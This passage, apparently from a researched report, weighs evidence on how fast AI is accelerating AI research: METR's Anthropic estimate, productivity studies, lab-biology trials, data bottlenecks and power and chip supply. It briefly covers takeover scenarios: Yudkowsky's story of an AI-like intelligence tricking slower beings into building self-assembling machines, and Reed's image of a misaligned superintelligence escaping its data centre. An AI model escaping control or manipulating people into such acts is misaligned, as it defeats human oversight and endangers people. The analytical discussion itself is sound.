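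AI still contributed mostly by helping human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. This is consistent with Naam's evidence from OpenAI, but he and METR disagree about how much a company can gain before AI works alone.

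### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, but not what that material contained.

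Outsiders can therefore read the 1.9 estimate but can't recalculate it from the underlying test results. They have even less evidence about the cause of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would matter most to this dispute.

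Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

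Both organisations have a stake in the results. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. However, thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because the results exceeded these expectations, they are less likely to reflect wishful thinking.

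METR suggested two ways its result could mislead. The company's records might understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Or the acceleration might affect only well-specified tasks, which a computer or language model can grade, and not messier work. In the second case, AI could speed up the parts of research that have a clear score while people did the rest at their old pace.

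### Why Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

Anthropic's figures seem to conflict. By its measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

| What the figure measures | Period | Figure |
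|---|---|---|
| Code written per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the earlier level |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic's estimate of its overall research speed | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| Speed-up reported in the Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Staff's estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
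| METR's estimate of benchmark progress | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

These figures describe different stages of the process, and the gains shrink from code to capabilities. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR (2026) lists possible reasons in a July note. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job, researchers may ask it for programs of little value that they would never have written themselves, and staff may let AI write code because they enjoy working that way.

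The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor guide to speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude needs some time for the work it leads, or larger, because it also helps people with the rest. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which adds to the uncertainty.

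Research needs compute as well as labour. The METR note guesses that Anthropic's research and development as a whole will go twice as fast when AI makes its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra does a similar calculation but starts from a doubling of the growth in capabilities, which is harder to achieve. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms, and the growth of training compute hasn't accelerated. If better algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of the growth in effective compute, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double that growth by themselves.

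Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important and that σ is 1, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in research output. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses a 2 to 3 times increase for algorithms, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. This requirement grows with time because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She guesses that it may now be about tenfold.

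Cotra's estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls and interviews. The Indian Express adds that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when using Mythos 5. The agreement means less than it seems to, because Cotra considers substantially more or less than tenfold plausible and people are bad at estimating such gains. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey whose small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence.

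But if the doubling between Mythos 5 and the newer model were real, it would strengthen the case for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for an explosion at about 15% more research productivity per index point. A doubling would meet that threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5.

Timing also explains part of the apparent conflict. Anthropic said in its August risk report that research wasn't yet going twice as fast, but Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a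 plausible cause.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A strict reader could disagree, since AI's part of the acceleration comes to only about 1.7 times the old rate if METR's guess of 80% is correct. But METR's confidence interval includes both 1.7 and 2, so these data can't distinguish "not quite double" from "about double".

thezvi also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads. His curve has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly reaching near full automation by the end of that year. The curve covers mostly easy tasks so far. If the remaining ones are harder, as Tadepalli's model assumes when it makes long tasks rare but important, the last part could take much longer than the first.

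### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. METR's findings influenced him, but he gives more weight to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI struggled with high-school competitions. It has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours.

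Mathematics involves more than solving problems, and Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this objection but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians solve most hard problems in the hope of understanding something new, whereas an AI company will use a method nobody understands if it makes training cheaper or models better. Trying thousands of unglamorous ideas would therefore be much more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

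His best example is the transformer. Researchers published this design in 2017, but many had already identified attention, its central component, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, the delay occurred because nobody had put the pieces together, not because researchers lacked chips.

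Hindsight makes this kind of example easy to find. Douglas knows which of many combinations worked, but researchers in 2015 would have needed computing power to test the others. Tests in mathematics also take much less computing power, so AI's success there is weaker evidence about a field where a test may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Patel doesn't think every job resembles mathematics. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like the gains Patel describes. Patel replies that he has long argued that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He considers it naive to conclude that a system such as GPT-6 can automate all office work.

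### Where the extra code goes in software firms

Software development is a more open test of whether bottlenecks move to other stages of work, because AI has already made one stage much faster. Three kinds of study measure different parts of the development process.

METR (2026) reports on trials that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task, which is the best way to test whether AI changes their speed. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In the later trial, developers who had taken part in the first one were 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

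METR believes that AI tools of late 2025 probably sped developers up, and that the trial understates the effect. Some developers and tasks dropped out, probably including those that would have gained most from AI, since developers who depend on AI have the most reason to avoid tasks they might have to do without it. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how long one person takes to do one task, not whether a firm finishes more products.

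He and colleagues examined later stages of the work in a study of 802 developers, published in July 2026. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, rose to 2.09 times the baseline, and review came under strain. Suppose a team used to submit 100 changes a week and its reviewers could check 120. At 2.09 times the old rate, the team submits 209 and review becomes the bottleneck, so either the backlog grows by 89 changes a week or reviewers spend less time on each one.

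Comparing output with a baseline can show that it rose at one stage and where work then piled up. The comparison alone can't show that AI caused the whole increase, because projects, staff and working practices also change over time. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure whether the extra changes were worth making.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that reach users, by only 30%. Suppose coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release and nothing else became faster. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise the number of releases by 30%, and even instant coding would raise it by only 56%. Coding's actual share of the time may be different, but the example shows how a large, accurately reported gain at one stage can lead to a small gain in output.

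This design can measure how much of a gain carries through to releases, but it can't show why the rest is lost. Review and testing may be delaying releases. Developers may also be putting more changes into each release, or writing code of little value. The difference matters for AI research because better tools can relieve a shortage of reviewers, but faster review won't help if the extra code wasn't useful.

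Researchers would have to follow the same firms for longer to tell a temporary bottleneck from a lasting one, because a single measurement soon after firms adopt AI would look the same in both cases. If releases catch up with coding after firms automate their review and testing, the bottleneck was temporary. If coding keeps speeding up for several years and releases still rise only slightly, even in firms that have reorganised their work, the bottleneck is probably lasting.

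AI companies could run a similar check on themselves. Suppose the labour gain at Anthropic doubled again, from 12 times to 24 times, while its experimental compute grew no faster than before. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 1, as Cotra assumes, research output would rise by another 41%. With a σ of 0.5, it would rise by only about 4%, because output would already be close to its ceiling of twice the original level.

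Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times for better algorithms is above that ceiling, which would count against a σ as low as 0.5. But at 1.5, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, algorithms would need to improve at most twice as fast, so the ceiling could still hold. Anthropic has records that could narrow this range, including those of its compute use for experiments, but METR saw them under access the public doesn't have.

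## Experiments and data from the physical world

Experiments on AI software need chips, but experiments on cells, materials and machines also take time that adding chips can't reduce. Verdon expects AI to gain control over matter slowly because it has to sample how matter behaves. Both this argument and the main reply to it are much older than his movement.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later receives a set that assembles itself into a tiny machine. Kelly thought that an AI smarter than people could well exist by 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the next day.

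Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem will solve it. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary measurements. Someone has to do the experiments, which take days, months or years in living things because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than real cells, but researchers would still have to check them against real cells, at the cells' pace.

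Kelly agreed that such an AI would speed up science, and hoped the speedup would be significant. His argument therefore counts against a cure for ageing within a day or a year of the AI's arrival, but it doesn't limit what could happen in ten years.

### Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky had argued the opposite four months earlier in a short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice that stars are changing brightness, one each second. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a single picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives. From a handful of these pictures they work out the physics of the universe the pictures come from. Much later they trick the slow-witted aliens who live there into mixing chemicals that form self-assembling machines. The takeover lasts about three days by the aliens'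 clocks. In this story the humans represent an AI and the aliens represent us.

According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of film. Yudkowsky went further and claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

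Information theory limits what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking out one hypothesis from a million takes at least 20 bits. A photograph contains millions of bits, so this limit still allows someone to learn a great deal from one. Worse reasoners need more data. Someone who ruled out only a quarter of the remaining possibilities with each observation would need about 48 observations instead of 20.

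But the bits have to be relevant to the question. A computational physicist argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. Gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height, so a webcam can't show that it changes with distance, let alone whether Newton or Einstein described the change correctly, and no amount of thought can recover a difference that the camera didn't record. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, which is easier to defend than claiming it would know the theory was true. But anyone who wants to build something needs to know which hypothesis is true.

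Much in the story also supports Kelly's view. The humans have to wait for each picture, and the third one makes them substantially revise their theory. They learn from physics papers that report the aliens' experiments, and at the end they depend on alien laboratories that work at alien speed.

Kelly and Yudkowsky therefore agree that an AI needs observations, but disagree about how much it can learn from each one. If a project needs n rounds of experiments, each designed in light of the last, and each round takes time t, the project takes at least n × t. Kelly's argument is about t, which biology often fixes, and Yudkowsky's is about n. If human biologists need 40 rounds of three weeks each, they take 120 weeks, or more than two years. An AI that learned ten times as much from each round would finish in 12 weeks, although the cells grew no faster. If it needed even one round, it would still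 take at least three weeks.

### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked in biology and neuroscience and has tried to estimate the combined effect. He is not an accelerationist, and in September 2026 he called for slower AI development. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks people should likewise ask what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five things.

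| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Find test-tube experiments that replace some animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator results | Help build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another move chaotically | Predict only slightly further ahead |
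| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy | Nothing |

Amodei still expects AI to make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could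 work on them in parallel.

He worries less about clinical trials than most sceptics do. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and only a huge study can detect a small benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments take a fixed time and must be done in sequence. Running a thousand projects at once produces more discoveries, but it doesn't make any single project finish sooner.

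The tenfold figure is a guess, and some of the evidence for it is weak. The same scientists may keep making discoveries because early success brought them better laboratories, and the delay over CRISPR is much easier to see in hindsight. But Amodei is also assuming a strong bottleneck. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million researchers, and he expects only about ten times the progress. He therefore accepts most of Kelly's premise, but still predicts a century of medical progress in about a decade.

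### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do the work. Concerned about misuse, they chose five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks without instructions or help.

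Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect, and the confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

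The clearest benefit was in growing cells. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. AI can't have made the cells grow faster, so the time saved probably came from avoiding failed attempts, the kind of gain we would expect if Yudkowsky's argument is right.

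AI did worse at a task that required specific DNA sequences, because it often got them wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

The trial is good evidence that test scores can overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. It also did not test the arrangement Amodei imagines, in which AI directs experienced technicians or robots.

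### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

Anthropic has since set up its own biology laboratory, where experts do the physical work. The company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. An expert would have needed weeks or months. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a reverse transcriptase gene and a gene for an unknown protein.

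The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Human scientists then built the system in the laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. Anthropic said it still didn't know what the system does, and it released the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

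A University of Copenhagen expert then disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery by itself. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports his statement that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* identifies him as the biologist Mestre. His team had studied the system and related molecules for four years without publishing, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three years. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on what his team told them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its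 biologists couldn't see records of that input.

The dispute affects what the 21 hours measure. If Claude had absorbed some of Mestre's findings, the search was partly recall. Anthropic denies this, but outsiders can't check the denial. Even if Anthropic is right, comparing 21 hours with four years would be misleading, because noticing a system takes much less work than studying it.

In either case, the agents searched sequences that laboratories had already collected. This supports Amodei's view that existing data contain undiscovered findings, but it also supports Kelly, because nobody could learn the system's function from the sequences alone. If finding a candidate takes an expert three months and establishing its function takes two years, an AI that cuts the search to a day shortens the project only from 27 months to about 24.

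### Cantrill's experience with computer hardware

Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, claimed in a talk that no AI could outperform a team of human engineers at building physical things, because the work is too complex. The talk included a case study from Oxide. He thinks success depends more on teamwork, character and resilience than on intelligence. Shapira (2025) completely disagrees with him in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*.

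Cantrill's account describes a single case, so it can show that something happened, but not how often it happens or whether a different approach would have worked. He is a good witness to what his engineers needed, but this doesn't show that an AI would need the same qualities or would lack them. A program can repeat a failed test all night without becoming discouraged, and its copies can share every result.

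The claim about complexity is harder to dismiss. If engineers can't predict from a design how a new computer will behave, they have to build and test it, and a more intelligent designer would probably have to as well. This delay can hold back AI, but only through the chip technology loop.

### Real-world data for training AI

AI systems also need data about the world to train on. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, thinks this need will prevent automated AI research from quickly producing an AI that is superhuman at everything. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) starts from the premise that AI becomes good at what it practises. AI companies can give it practice at programming because they have code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs they have only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

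A common reply is that future AI will learn more from less data, but Reed answers that this doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. An AI can't tell whether it has simulated an unfamiliar job correctly, and some facts, such as what customers will buy, don't exist until somebody offers them a product. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. An AI that improved itself in isolation could keep raising its scores without becoming more useful. Reed considers this good news, because AI would have to spread through the economy before it became superhuman at most things.

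Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) reports a stronger version of Reed's claim, in which AI research itself consists of many skills that take real experience to learn, such as designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed expects that the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. Small delays like this could add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already limits how fast it can work.

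Davidson replied in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that a shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research, but he doubts that it would stop a software explosion once one began. He expects it to slow the explosion in two ways. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but there will be no experts to copy once AI surpasses them. AI has also learned current methods from millions of articles and programs written by humans. If it invented a replacement for the transformer, there would be no such material to learn from, so it might use the new method less well than the old one. AI could write the missing material itself, but this would take time and computing power. Davidson would be surprised if these delays made the explosion take more than twice as long.

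Davidson's main argument is that a lack of data slows every step by about the same proportion, so it doesn't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Five steps take about 40 months. If a lack of data makes every step 50% longer, they take about 60 months, but each is still shorter than the last. A growing handicap would weaken the acceleration, and would cancel it if it lengthened each step by a further 25% compared with the previous one. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody can yet measure it.

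Davidson and Reed also disagree about whether AI could develop a good learning method without much contact with the world. Davidson distinguishes a trained system from the method that trained it. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced programs that mastered both. Human brains evolved for hunting but can learn string theory. Reed replies that evolution could select on varied real problems, which a data centre lacks. Davidson suggests developing the method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software and computer games. Success on those tests would be good evidence that the method is general, but it might still not work on a factory floor.

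For jobs outside AI research, Davidson calculates that 1,000 people who recorded their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. That could be enough for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person. But the recordings would miss any result that takes longer than four months, such as whether a business decision turned out well five years later. Davidson expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, although he admits that companies may refuse to share their data.

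An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Reed thinks that better data, not better algorithms, produced most of the recent gains in AI's efficiency, and Davidson finds it plausible that data produced a large part. If so, past trends in software progress partly reflect human expertise that AI will eventually exhaust. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests to measure how much data contributed. For example, a company could train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, then compare the results.

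### Whether AI research needs physical experiments

AI research mostly doesn't need physical experiments, because researchers test algorithms in training runs. Davidson adds that AI companies have full access to the setting where automated researchers would work, because the research is their own. If AI does part of the job badly, they can watch it fail and design practice tasks to correct the weakness.

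Reed's list of research skills includes some physical work, such as producing chips and running huge computing clusters. But a software explosion uses chips that already exist, and running them should take roughly the same number of technicians however fast the algorithms improve.

Slow feedback is a more serious difficulty. A company may need months of training runs to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, so it collects few examples of good judgement for AI to learn from. Kelly's point about calendar time therefore applies inside a data centre too, although more chips or smaller tests could shorten the wait there, and they can't speed up a cell's metabolism. AI could also improve on a company's tests without becoming a better researcher, as Goodhart's law warns. The company can check whether the AI's ideas produce better models for the same computing power, but it still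 needs a reliable way to judge which models are better.

The objection from physical experiments is therefore mainly about what AI could do outside AI development. Amodei makes the same distinction in a footnote to his essay. He expects AI to help build better AI and keep getting smarter quickly, while other factors limit its effect on science outside AI.

An AI could then be superhuman at AI research but inexperienced in medicine or manufacturing. Reed imagines a misaligned superintelligence leaving its data centre and doing as badly as he does at a complicated board game, where his careful plans collapse within minutes. This is somewhat reassuring about physical technologies, which need practice and experiments, but less so about computer systems. Davidson expects companies to train their research AIs in cybersecurity too, because the skills overlap, and AI agents have already broken into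 other organisations' systems without any practice in the physical world.

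## Electricity, chips and construction

Verdon's most practical argument is that nobody can build power stations fast enough to keep adding GPUs. Shortages of power and chips are already slowing the construction of data centres. These shortages limit how fast companies can add chips, but a software intelligence explosion depends mostly on what companies can do with the chips they already have.

### How much electricity AI uses

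All data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is about 1.7% of the world's consumption. Use by data centres that specialise in AI grew 50%. The agency projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Its later World Energy Outlook 2026 gives 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

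Using 485 terawatt-hours over a year means drawing about 55 gigawatts (GW) on average, though data centres can draw more at their peak. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA puts worldwide data-centre capacity at 120 GW, with another 120 GW due by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when construction is finished.

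The largest data centers now use as much power as San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. About a fifth of Epoch's estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of these three is uncertain.

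According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. The two trends imply that work per watt at the largest sites doubles roughly every two years, so computing capacity could still grow if the supply of electricity were fixed.

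Known plans suggest that the power trend may slow. The largest site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record doubled every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by then. But Epoch counts only projects already started, and someone could still start and finish a larger one. SpaceX alone hopes to add 10 GW of capacity in 2027.

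### What is in short supply

The world still has room to generate more electricity. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects countries to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next ten years, up from 5,000 GW in the past decade (Infobae, *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década*, 2026). The 120 GW of new data centres expected by 2030 is about 1% of the 12,000 GW.

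Getting the electricity to a particular site is harder. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for a grid connection. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers plan far more data-centre capacity than local grids can support at peak demand, though the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it.

| What has to be built | Typical time | Source |
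|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centre | Under two years for the fastest | Epoch AI |
| Renewable power plant | One to five years | Tom's Hardware, from the IEA |
| Transmission lines | Three to five times longer | Tom's Hardware, from the IEA |
| Stock of chips with a new technology | Many months | Forethought |
| New chip factory | Years | Forethought |

Some developers avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power from natural gas. At Colossus 2, SpaceX has assembled 89 turbines with a capacity of about 2.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Emissions rules, rather than a shortage of equipment, will eventually limit SpaceX to about half of that capacity, but Mississippi, where the turbines stand, lets it run the rest until July 2027.

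The IEA calculates that a data centre generating its own power from gas needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable. Gas turbines are also scarce, because orders jumped 70% in 2025. If a manufacturer's output had matched its orders before the jump and did not grow, each year of orders at the new level would add more than eight months to the queue. Shortages of transformers, which change the voltage between a power line and a site, build up in the same way.

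Chips have a longer supply chain. AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them, and the IEA expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, is another bottleneck. Manufacturers eventually need new factories to produce many more processors, and those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes the most advanced kind, and it can't deliver more until its suppliers provide more lenses, mirrors and lasers.

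A lack of money or local consent could also slow construction. The IEA warns that technology companies can no longer pay for all of it themselves, so its pace depends on investor sentiment. In August, however, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. According to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, lawsuits and fierce opposition have delayed the start of a Utah project that would use more electricity than the whole state if it reached its full 9 GW.

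These shortages slow AI's growth. The IEA says supply chains impose a "speed limit" on data centres, and it lowered its outlook for their electricity use to allow for this. But it still projects that their electricity use will double in five years, and it thinks investment in removing the bottlenecks could push growth after 2030 above its projection. This fits Verdon's prediction of a temporary plateau better than it fits a permanent cap, although so far the evidence shows slower growth and no plateau.

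Long lead times matter most when demand changes suddenly. Companies can still grow quickly by ordering equipment years ahead, as they did for the sites opening now. But if an AI company automated its research and immediately wanted ten times as much power, it would have to rely for a year or more on what it and its suppliers had already ordered. A fast software explosion would therefore run almost entirely on chips that existed or were on order when it began.

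### What one gigawatt of chips could do

Kiplinger, using Epoch's data, gives Colossus 2 the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 processor. At 946 MW, that is about 1.16 million units per gigawatt. Epoch, whose method is reproduced in *Largest AI Data Center*, rates each unit at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. A gigawatt of such chips can therefore perform at most 2.3 × 10²¹ of these operations a second.

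Two assumptions turn this into a number of AI workers:

- The chips run at a fifth of their maximum speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.
- Each worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Forethought assumes that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which comes to this rate over thirty years.

The gigawatt could then run about 460,000 workers at once. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours as 1.9 million people with 40-hour weeks. Each would use about 2.2 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times as much as a human brain. Cooling and other overheads might raise this to 3 kilowatts, which costs 30 cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

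The second assumption is weaker. A language model that used a trillion parameters for each fragment of text, at two operations per parameter, and produced a hundred fragments a second would need a fifth of the assumed computation, so the same chips could run 2.3 million workers. Nobody knows how much computation a fully capable AI researcher would need, and the true number of workers could be ten times higher or lower than 460,000.

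If software became ten times as efficient to run, the gigawatt would support 4.6 million workers instead of 460,000, without another chip or power station. To get the same increase from hardware, the company would need nine more gigawatts of similar chips, which is more than half the current capacity of all 93 sites the IEA tracks.

A tenfold efficiency gain is plausible, since the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year through better software and hardware. But total energy use has kept rising, partly because people moved on to more demanding tasks. Generating video or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the next generation of AI workers each needed ten times as much computation, the gigawatt would still run only 460,000 of them, though each would be more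 capable.

### Software improvement on a fixed power supply

People who worry about an explosion reply to the power argument by calculating what could happen without more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, assumes a constant number of chips. It says there is a good chance that returns to research are high enough for the number of digital researchers to keep doubling until the process reaches some other limit.

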